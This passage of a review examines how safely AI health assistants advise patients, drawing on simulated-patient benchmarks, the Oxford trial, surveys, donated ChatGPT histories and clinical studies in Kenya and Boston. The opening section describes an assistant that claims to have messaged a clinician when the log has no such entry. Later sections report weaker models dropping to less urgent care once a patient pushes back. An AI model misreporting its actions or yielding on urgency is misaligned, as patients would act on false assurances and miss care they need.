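The patient says thank you and ends the conversation, believing he has everything he asked for. He is about to take more of the drug that may be harming him while he waits for a call that nobody knows they need to make.

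The jury reads the same polite exchange alongside the log and the patient's hidden symptoms. The refill request was technically correct, and the replies were short and clear, so the assistant could earn good marks for conversational quality. But it automatically gets the lowest safety mark if it claims to have messaged a clinician and the log has no matching entry. A live service could check the reply against the log before showing it to the patient.

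A good assistant would have asked about his symptoms and his use of ibuprofen before requesting anything. It would then have explained why he should not get more without a doctor's advice, and either sent his primary care doctor an urgent message or put him in the queue for a video visit. It would also have told him that it could not contact the specialist.

### Finding out what a patient can do

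An assistant can't allow for a stolen inhaler unless someone tells it about the theft. The Colorado team built a chatbot to ask patients in emergency departments about such problems, including those with housing, food, transport, money and safety, and to pass the answers to staff. They tested it on 27 invented patients before any real patient used it. A social worker with more than 20 years of experience played every patient. Using another model to play them would have been cheaper but perhaps less realistic. A social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician then rated each conversation on ten yes-or-no criteria.

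The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4o, understood what patients told it in 98% of ratings but collected enough information to plan care in only 59%. The second figure was 83% for patients with transport problems and 75% for those with money problems, but 20% for those who used drugs or alcohol. The social worker noted that one patient "had to say it overtly for the bot to capture". There were only four transport cases and four financial ones, but the results suggest that a chatbot can learn about the most common practical obstacles by asking.

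The chatbot made no referrals, so the study did not test whether the patient then gets help she can use. One of the invented patients is a 78-year-old woman in a rural area who misses appointments because she has no transport. An assistant that knew this would not just book her another appointment, but referring her to a ride service wouldn't help either if the service didn't cover her address. To find a service she could use, someone would have to check the area it covers, its cost, its opening hours and whether it had room for her.

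The chatbot's handling of emergencies raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Its instructions were to stop the interview and alert the care team if it detected one. The raters often thought that it handled danger badly, and in the cases with urgent needs it met the safety criterion in only 42% of ratings. The researchers attribute this mainly to the planned stop, since the raters had expected it to ask more. They now plan to have the chatbot tell patients with a new medical complaint to press their call light. A patient in a hospital bed can do this herself, and it works even if the chatbot's own alert fails, but the same sentence would be useless to someone at home. (The physician who wrote the chatbot's instructions co-founded the company that intends to deploy it, but did not rate the conversations.)

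### When the patient says it won't work

When patients object to advice, the assistant has a chance to correct an infeasible suggestion. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) examines how models handle this and other difficult behaviour. The researchers collected 692 real and role-played consultations in English and Chinese in which patients contradicted themselves, stated something false, diagnosed themselves, or refused or questioned care. They cut off each consultation after the difficult remark and had 11 models write the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures, and people reviewed them.

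Models had the most trouble with contradictions. In one consultation, a parent said both that the baby had started on a little millet porridge and that the baby had had no new foods. Models often accepted one version without asking which was right. The 91 consultations with contradictions produced 100 confirmed failures in 1,001 replies, but GPT-5 accounted for only two of those failures.

Resistance to care seemed to cause far fewer problems. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave in too easily to 21 of the 261 patients who refused or questioned care. The other ten models did so only three times in a combined 2,610 replies.

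That result is less reassuring than it looks, because a reply failed only if it accepted the patient's refusal without examining it. Suppose a patient says she can't come to the clinic because she has no car. A model that told her again, more firmly, to come would probably pass. The test was designed to catch models that abandon good advice, and it doesn't measure whether they suggest an alternative when a patient can't follow that advice.

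Triage marks in PatientAgentBench were lowest with sceptical, stoic and terse patients, and GPT-5.5's average varied by 0.79 points depending on the patient's personality. The weakest models sometimes recommended the right level of care, then agreed to less urgent care when the patient pushed back.

An assistant has to judge how urgently a patient needs care separately from how she will get it. If a woman with chest pain says she has no car, she still needs emergency care, and the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance. Agreeing to a video visit next week would be dangerous, and telling her again to drive to the hospital wouldn't help. If she only needs a routine blood test, a later date or a closer laboratory may be acceptable.

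Li and colleagues tried instructions like these, telling models to acknowledge a patient's objection, consider whether it was reasonable in the circumstances and discuss the options. Together with instructions for the other three behaviours, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures from 14 to 5, as graded by GPT-4o. But in 23 of 352 ordinary consultations, compared with none before, the model corrected patients who had said nothing wrong. Some of these 23 cases may be grading errors, because GPT-4o's grades matched human judgement only about 78% of the time.

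In 189 cases, a simulated patient continued the conversation after a model's failed reply, and the model corrected itself in only four. The simulated patient had to keep to the facts and concerns of the original consultation, so it was unlikely to point out the mistake. A real patient might object to an impossible suggestion at once, or might give up and close the app.

### What the simulated clinic leaves out

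Simulated patients disclose their problems more neatly than real ones do. Clinicians gave PatientAgentBench's conversations an average of 4.78 out of 5 for realism, but noticed that patients occasionally used clinical phrases such as "crisis level symptoms". More than half of the simulated patients had the cooperative personality, described as trusting, clear and patient. Each kept the same temperament throughout, whereas a real patient may become frightened after bad news or not mention money until asked twice.

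The instructions to the simulated patient also make some infeasible actions hard to detect. They tell the patient to choose from the options the assistant offers, and those for the sceptical personality specify "No mention of practical barriers". A simulated patient with no car may therefore accept an appointment on the other side of town, and the jury will see a successful booking. PatientAgentBench provides strong evidence about false claims, which the log exposes, but very little about whether patients could afford or reach the care the assistant arranged.

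The simulated clinic has no prices either. An assistant can put a patient in the video queue without mentioning a fee, but Amazon charges $29 for a telehealth visit outside its introductory offer and membership plans, which some patients can't afford.

The simulation also doesn't include a closed clinic unless someone adds one. PatientAgentBench has some of the necessary parts, because it generates opening hours for each office and the patient and assistant share a clock. But the model playing the patient has no tools and can't make a phone call. If the assistant advises the patient to ring the clinic at 9 pm on a Friday, the simulation doesn't show that nobody would answer. Raters in Kenya have judged how well answers fit local resources, which requires local knowledge that a generated clinic and town can't supply.

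PatientAgentBench creates the patient and the clinic separately, so researchers could test an assistant on the same patient in different circumstances. The woman on apixaban could have an open clinic in one run and a closed one in the next, or the 78-year-old could have a car in only one of two runs. If the assistant gave the same advice both times, the patient would be unable to follow it in at least one run, and the researchers would know which fact the assistant had failed to ask about or use.

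## What patients and doctors do with a flawed answer

An error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Simulated patients can't show how often that happens, because they follow their instructions. Real patients may ignore an answer, check it, misunderstand it or follow it exactly, and a doctor who reviews a draft reply may correct it or send it unchanged.

### Who asks, and what they do next

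KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor about their physical health. Among those who had asked about physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health.

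People who did not follow up were not necessarily at risk, since many questions don't need a doctor. The figures also don't show whether the others followed up before or after acting on the answer. But young adults stand out. Of those aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had done so without following up, or nearly six in ten of those who asked. Young users were also far more likely to cite having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment as a major reason for using AI (38%, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over). Some of them cannot follow advice to see their usual doctor.

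In late 2025, Gallup asked 5,660 adults more directly about skipped care. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 14% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days skipped seeing a provider because of what the AI told them. West Health puts this at roughly 14 million Americans, but 14% of the 66 million it counts as having used AI for health is about nine million. Some of these people were probably right not to go, and the survey didn't establish how many needed care.

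Many people ask when no clinic is open. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot worldwide in January 2026. Questions about symptoms and emotional health rose in the evening and at night. In the Gallup survey, 42% of recent users said they turned to AI partly because they wanted help outside business hours. If a model tells these people to ring their clinic, they often can't do so until morning.

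Nearly one in five Copilot conversations concerned a particular person's symptoms or condition, and about one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child, parent or partner. A daughter asking about her father may not know which tablets he takes, so she may be unable to answer even if the model asks the right question. Among conversations about getting care, 43% were about finding a nearby provider, which depends on local facts that a model may not have. The researchers, who work for Microsoft, used language models to classify summaries of the conversations and did not read the originals. Their study describes what people ask and does not assess the quality of the answers.

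### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what people do with a model's advice in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. Sivanathan and colleagues cited this study. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider in each scenario.

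Participants imagined that they were the patient in a scenario, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS's. Each of the four groups provided 600 answers, with no more than two from any one person. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

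| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who had no model, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one than the people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

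The often-quoted gap between 94.9% for the models alone and 34.5% for people using them is about naming conditions, but a patient's safety depends more on choosing the right level of care. The models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at this than the people using it. Even if every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the advice, many would have gone to the wrong place or stayed at home when they shouldn't have.

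Participants who had used GPT-4o gave no better answers than the control group, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### How the right advice got lost

In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, 26 percentage points less often than when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 percentage points less often than the conversations did.

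To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three could have pointed to gallstones. A doctor would have asked, because patients often don't know which details matter. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

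The models also misinterpreted what participants wrote. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, it started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, neither of which would work for someone in the UK.

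The most serious example involved the bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant got advice to go to the emergency room or call emergency services. The other got a reply that this might be a migraine or tension headache, with suggestions to rest in a dark room, drink fluids and take painkillers, according to the transcripts in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

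The reply about migraine is incomplete. It contained no question about how the headache had started, and its only advice on when to seek help was to consult a professional if symptoms persisted or worsened, without specifying which symptoms or how soon. The scenario had described the pain as sudden, so the participant could have supplied this detail if asked. The reply did not indicate that this detail would have changed the advice.

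Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at recognising the correct ones. Some relied on the model's manner, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

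People without medical training can sometimes correct a model's mistakes. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 initially misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant redirected it and reached a correct conclusion.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users did better than people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right level of care in 57.3%. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did in it. This is a reason for caution about tests that use simulated patients, such as PatientAgentBench, although its patients have more varied personalities.

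### Would the result be different today?

The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people who use them will do any better.

Improved models should help with part of the problem. Recent models ask patients questions more often, and a question about how the headache started might have changed the advice. It is harder to predict whether people would still discard good suggestions. They might discard fewer if the model gave one clear instruction instead of several possibilities, but they would then have no alternative when the instruction was wrong.

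*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) follows up on the trial by testing models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It argues that benchmarks start too late, with a case somebody has already organized, and so never test the stage when a patient is working out what to mention. Its test examines whether a model asks key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and adjusts its advice when information is missing. These behaviors can help, but measuring them doesn't show what people do with the answers. Finding that out would take another trial with human participants.

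The trial's participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 each and had less reason to persist than someone in pain. A real patient might describe her symptoms more fully because she can feel them, but fear might also make her think less clearly. This trial can't show which effect is larger.

### Can readers tell a good answer from a bad one?

Participants in the Oxford study had to describe a problem as well as interpret the reply. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people only to judge finished answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model write its own answer to each. Four physicians then judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, replying yes, maybe or no. Based on their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were classed as high accuracy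 and 44% as low accuracy.

The researchers selected 30 answers from each group, along with 30 written by doctors, and recruited 300 people for three experiments. In the first, each participant read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one. They were right 50–53% of the time, about the same as chance. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

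In the second experiment, participants judged the answers without knowing the source. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors', including potentially harmful advice, and some said they would seek medical attention they didn't need. In the third experiment, participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them.

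Length does not explain these ratings, because answers of all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words. The answers also did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula, but participants reported understanding the AI's answers better.

An answer could be labeled "low accuracy" after three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes", without any physician calling it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that readers found doubtful answers about as complete as a doctor's, which matters particularly for omissions, but it doesn't show that people accept plainly false advice as readily as good advice. Participants were also judging strangers' problems and predicting what they would do, and the doctors' answers were brief online replies, some with typing errors.

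People who regularly use AI for health are more confident that they can spot false information from chatbots. When KFF polled 2,480 adults in May 2026, 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, compared with 51% of those who used it less often or never. Regular users may have learned to spot errors, or they may have noticed few.

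### A doctor in between

The usual remedy is for a clinician to read the answer before it reaches the patient. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. The doctors reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before sending it. Four of the drafts contained errors.

Medical Economics lists the four flawed drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach bug. The drafts about the clot and the child are incomplete answers because they left out the need for urgent care. The vaccination advice is closest to policy nonalignment, if the patient's health service had adopted the newer guidance.

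PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with a draft about a child, although the child's symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis. If doctors missed errors at the average rate, their review would reduce a 0.5% error rate only to about 0.33%.

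Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reading drafts carefully would therefore overestimate how carefully they read. Of the doctors, 90% trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

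The doctors were reading invented messages with no patient waiting, so they may have been less careful than they are at work. But four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a far higher rate than a good service would have. Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable. If so, doctors might catch an even smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

An older study, published in 2024 by Mass General Brigham, a health system in Boston, found that a draft can influence even doctors who edit it. The study used GPT-4 to generate 100 scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question from the patient. Six radiation oncologists wrote replies from scratch, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4. Their edited versions were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies they had written themselves.

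The oncologists judged 58.3% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable to send without editing. They thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if sent unedited and that 0.6% could pose a risk of death, most often because the draft did not urge the patient to get immediate care. Since 0.6% of 100 drafts is less than one draft, the percentages presumably count individual ratings, and the figure for risk of death may come from a single rating. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so neither risk percentage shows how often today's drafts are dangerous. The kind of error is the more lasting finding, because most doctors missed the same omission in the planted drafts.

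Doctors are much better at catching errors in some other kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking such a note usually knows what she meant to say, and a misheard word often looks odd. With a draft reply, she has to work out what the patient needed and compare that with a draft that already reads well. Even in notes, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*.

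Evidence from live services is also more reassuring than the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit the ones they used. This gives patients some protection, but clinicians set aside or edited the drafts partly because they were poor. The newer drafts that Cao and colleagues tested seemed to need less editing than Epic's, but the study did not establish that they were clinically safe. As drafts improve, doctors will have less reason to rewrite them and fewer chances to notice what they leave out.

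Doctors may still be better off with a model than without one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions, without being warned beforehand that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Clinicians in Kenya likewise adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations they saw. A model can cause such errors and still improve accuracy overall. Suppose that a doctor would get 70 of 100 cases right alone, and a model gets 86 right. If she always adopts the model's answer, she gains 16 correct decisions on balance, but she may also get ten cases wrong that she would have got right.

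### Which errors could a patient notice?

None of these experiments measured how often patients catch each of the three errors. The following is therefore inference, partly from the experiments and partly from what a patient would need to know to recognise each error.

Patients are best placed to notice infeasible actions because they know their own circumstances. Someone in Britain, for example, is likely to know that Triple Zero is not the local emergency number. Patients who don't notice at once will usually find out when they try to follow the advice, though perhaps too late. False reports, such as a model's claim to have messaged the surgical team, are the exception.

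A patient can notice policy nonalignment by comparing the answer with the clinic's instructions. Even then, the woman who takes apixaban might assume that skipping five doses is the same as stopping 48 hours before the procedure. If she has lost the clinic's letter, or it never included the rule, she has only the assistant's version.

Omissions are usually the hardest errors to notice, especially for patients, who lack the medical knowledge that helps expert graders think of what is missing. The planted-error study supports this inference indirectly, since most doctors missed the omissions despite their training. Surveys of users are also unlikely to reveal omissions, because people can report only the dangers they recognise. In West Health's survey, the 11% of recent users who said that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe would not include those who noticed nothing wrong.

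Patients can notice some omissions more easily than others. If a patient asks whether to take tonight's tablet before a procedure and when to restart afterwards, and the reply covers only tonight, she can tell that half of her question is unanswered and ask again. Nothing alerts her when the reply leaves out a warning sign she has never heard of, or when the model doesn't ask her a question it should have asked.

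## Evidence from real conversations, live services and case reports

Researchers who have a patient's conversation with a model can look for omissions the patient couldn't report, such as a missing warning. They have done this with donated chat histories, clinics' records and supervised trials, though the largest collection of conversations doesn't include health outcomes. Doctors have also published a few case reports of patients who came to harm, but the best-known one doesn't include the conversation.

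### Donated ChatGPT histories

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories. The 202,590 conversations ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 users concerned health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, scored ChatGPT's replies for safety using rules from *Safe for Whom?* by Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025). It rated how likely each reply was to cause harm, how severe the harm could be and how well the reply guarded against it, then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and classed it as high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

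Most conversations scored well. The median was 6 in all four countries, and the most common score was 7. But a substantial minority of conversations in every country were high-risk.

| | Health conversations | High-risk conversations | Users with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6,343 | 21.5% | 58.3% |
| Nigeria | 2,976 | 20.6% | 51.6% |
| Brazil | 4,657 | 22.3% | 58.5% |
| Pakistan | 1,579 | 26.3% | 61.7% |

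The last column covers only people who had asked about health. It comes to 433 users, or 57% of those people and 35% of everyone who donated a history.

The risk depended mainly on the kind of question. Requests for general health information were high-risk 8–12% of the time, compared with 33–40% for questions about symptoms and 40–48% for questions about a condition, its treatment or ongoing care. The average therefore understates the risk for people who are ill.

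The scoring rules may explain some of this difference. They call for an overall score of 2 or 3 whenever the potential harm is severe enough to put someone in hospital, even if it is unlikely, and good safeguards can add only one point. A sensible reply about chest pain could therefore score 3 simply because chest pain can be dangerous. Even if only scores of 1 and 2 counted as high-risk, 14–20% of conversations would still be in that group.

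One of the researchers also read 100 conversations from each country and found a specific fault in all 128 that Gemini had classed as high-risk. This is weaker evidence than a blind review by clinicians, because the researcher was looking for faults in conversations that Gemini had already flagged. The researcher's review also can't show how many unsafe replies Gemini missed.

Omissions were common among these faults. In 56 of the 128 conversations, ChatGPT either failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Nine lacked a necessary safety warning. These may overlap with the 56, so omissions affected 44% to 51% of the high-risk conversations. One user asked about chest pain during exertion and got a list of harmless causes. Another, who had severe anaemia with a haemoglobin level of 6.6 (about half of normal), got advice on diet and exercise instead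 of being told to see a doctor urgently.

Policy nonalignment was harder to identify because the researchers did not compare replies with the rules of each user's health service. In the clearest example, a reply advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease, contrary to guidelines. The researchers had no category for advice that a user could not carry out, so the study gives no rate for infeasible actions.

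Models refer people more reliably in tests than in real conversations. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that highly urgent questions almost always led to an explicit or urgent referral. This is consistent with the donated histories, where ChatGPT played down the severity or urgency of a problem in only eight of the 128 conversations, and most of the missing referrals were for people who needed a professional but did not have an obvious emergency.

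### What the user had said before

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then rescored the replies, taking into account what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations. They used GPT-5-mini to extract lasting facts, such as chronic illnesses, habits and family circumstances, and Gemini to judge whether each reply was safe for that user. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 users, had enough earlier history to be rescored.

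| | High-risk without the user's history | High-risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

The high-risk share rose by 13–17 percentage points in each of the four countries. In total, about 1,030 conversations moved into the high-risk group and about 150 moved out. Roughly one in four conversations that had seemed acceptable was unsafe for the person who asked.

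For example, a user in India asked about toning muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting exercises. The reply scored 6 when judged without the user's history. The score fell to 1 when the history was included, because the user had previously mentioned surgery on the small intestine, after which heavy lifting can cause a hernia. Fitness advice showed the largest increase in every country, and 55–68% of fitness conversations were high-risk when scored with the user's history.

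These higher rates do not apply to health conversations in general, because the 5,657 conversations were riskier to begin with, at 29.3% compared with about 22% for the full set.

The second set of instructions may also have made Gemini stricter. Gemini had to look for vulnerabilities in the user's profile and could take off a point for highly vulnerable users. The researchers point out that the ratings for likelihood, severity and safeguards also worsened, although their definitions had not changed. The extra rule is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. But listing a user's vulnerabilities first may lead a model to rate almost any advice as dangerous. Scoring some replies against a different user's profile would show how large this effect is.

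The study also does not establish that ChatGPT ignored information it had. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually disclosed the relevant fact, either in the same conversation or an earlier one. But ChatGPT's access to earlier conversations depends on its memory features and the user's settings, so in some cases it may not have had access to information about the surgery or illness.

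Giving the model more information about the user may help, but perhaps not enough. Kempermann and colleagues used invented users and had a model judge the replies. Scores for replies to the most vulnerable users fell from about 5 to 3 when the judge could see their circumstances. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question, choosing either those that people said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version closed the gap completely. These results depend on the judge's scores, which the researchers did not formally validate against human ratings.

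### Were newer models less safe?

In the donated histories, the share of high-risk conversations rose with successive versions of ChatGPT until GPT-5.1. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost identical rates, which were between those of the two models in the first columns below.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
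| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe GPT-5.2 as an improvement only in India and Nigeria, although its rate was lower than GPT-5.1's in all four countries. The GPT-5.2 figures are the least certain because they come from 30 to 282 conversations per country.

The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, so a change in topics does not explain it. It also appeared among people who used more than one version. The 240 users who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health had high-risk conversations 19.0% of the time with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

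Longer conversations might explain part of it, because each conversation takes the score of its worst reply and every extra reply is another chance to score badly. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep users talking for longer and refuse fewer questions. A rate per reply would help separate changes in length from changes in the quality of the advice. Users may also have brought more serious problems to ChatGPT as they came to trust it, and adjusting for the type of question would not remove that effect.

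The result is compatible with OpenAI's report of a large fall in factual problems, since a factually correct reply can still omit necessary advice to see a doctor.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, and their data support this for the people they studied. The participants were paid online workers who volunteered their histories, and in India and Pakistan most were young men. Nobody followed up on their health, so the study can't show whether the riskier conversations led to more harm. It also ends before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.

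### A tool for clinicians in Kenya

Two studies at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, followed patients. They examined AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians. Patients never see its output. Most of its users are clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe independently. In the first version, a clinical officer entered notes on the patient and pressed a button, and GPT-4o commented on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

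The earlier study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, covers 1,469 visits between July and September 2024. Although 99% of the responses aligned with local guidelines, 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. The Kenyan physicians who reviewed the responses considered the safety concern major in 37 of the 115 and minor in 78. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine, in 54 responses, and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis, in 37.

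The physicians found only seven responses that conflicted with what patients could afford or with their circumstances. But the notes described a relevant constraint in just 316 visits, so the tool failed in about 2% of the cases where it needed to adapt. The physicians also couldn't know about constraints that nobody had written down, such as a patient's inability to pay for a second visit. And the study reports that unsuitable advice often involved tests the clinics didn't offer or medicines missing from local lists, which is hard to reconcile with a count of seven.

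Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of the 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42, a total of 58%. (The 59% that Sivanathan and colleagues cite probably comes from adding two rounded percentages.) Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have made a patient safer.

The 58% probably overstates how often the tool misled people. When the researchers later audited the 37 major concerns, they found that one physician had raised ten of them and that many were matters of judgement. Most were omissions. In some, the clinician had already written down an unsuitable treatment and the tool endorsed it, so the clinician could "adopt" the harmful advice just by leaving the plan unchanged. The tool failed to prevent these mistakes but did not introduce them.

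The physicians had a safety concern about 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before consulting the tool, nearly five times the rate of harmful advice from the model. This ratio is only approximate because the physicians answered different questions about the notes and the model's responses. They found no patients harmed by the tool's advice.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a later version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. This version automatically displayed comments and a green, yellow or red signal, depending on how serious a problem it had found. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers, about half of them using the tool, saw 9,691 patients.

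The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a diagnosis missed. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial did not establish that the tool reduces treatment failures, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

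A panel of physicians also reviewed 1,000 responses that had triggered a red signal and rated 42 of them (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This rate is not comparable with the earlier study's 7.8%, because the panel reviewed only responses with red signals and used a different scale.

The panel disagreed with the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 42 responses were unsafe or inappropriate, so at least 674 of these disagreements were about advice that the panel considered safe or neutral. Clinicians seem to have ignored good advice, or followed only part of it, much more often than they followed bad advice.

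During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and six died. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this does not rule out rare harms, and that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. By the rule of three, finding no attributable event among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 1,560.

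Neither study can show what would happen if patients used such a tool alone. In Kenya, a clinician examined the patient, gave the model notes and decided what to do with its reply, so the trial's outcomes reflect the safety of the clinician and the tool together. Patients using a chatbot at home have no clinician to examine them or assess the reply.

### One hundred supervised conversations

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with 100 patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary, but in 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read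 them.

A physician watched all 100 conversations live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop a conversation if the patient seemed likely to harm someone, became very distressed by the chatbot or asked to stop, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. No conversation met any of these criteria.

But the supervisors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms that AMIE had not sufficiently explored, to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it said a past operation was still to come. The first two interventions supplied the follow-up question and safety-netting that an incomplete answer lacks.

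These three cases are a better guide to what might happen without a supervisor than the fact that no conversation was stopped. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 8.5%. With no stops in 100 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% for conversations serious enough to stop, or 300 in every 10,000.

Even these limits apply only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already redirected people who needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send such patients to emergency care. The researchers also excluded anyone who was pregnant, had a mental health complaint or lacked a laptop or desktop computer. Two people who had booked appointments for other reasons passed this screening but turned out during the chat to want help with pregnancy or mental health. Such patients would regularly use a service open to everyone.

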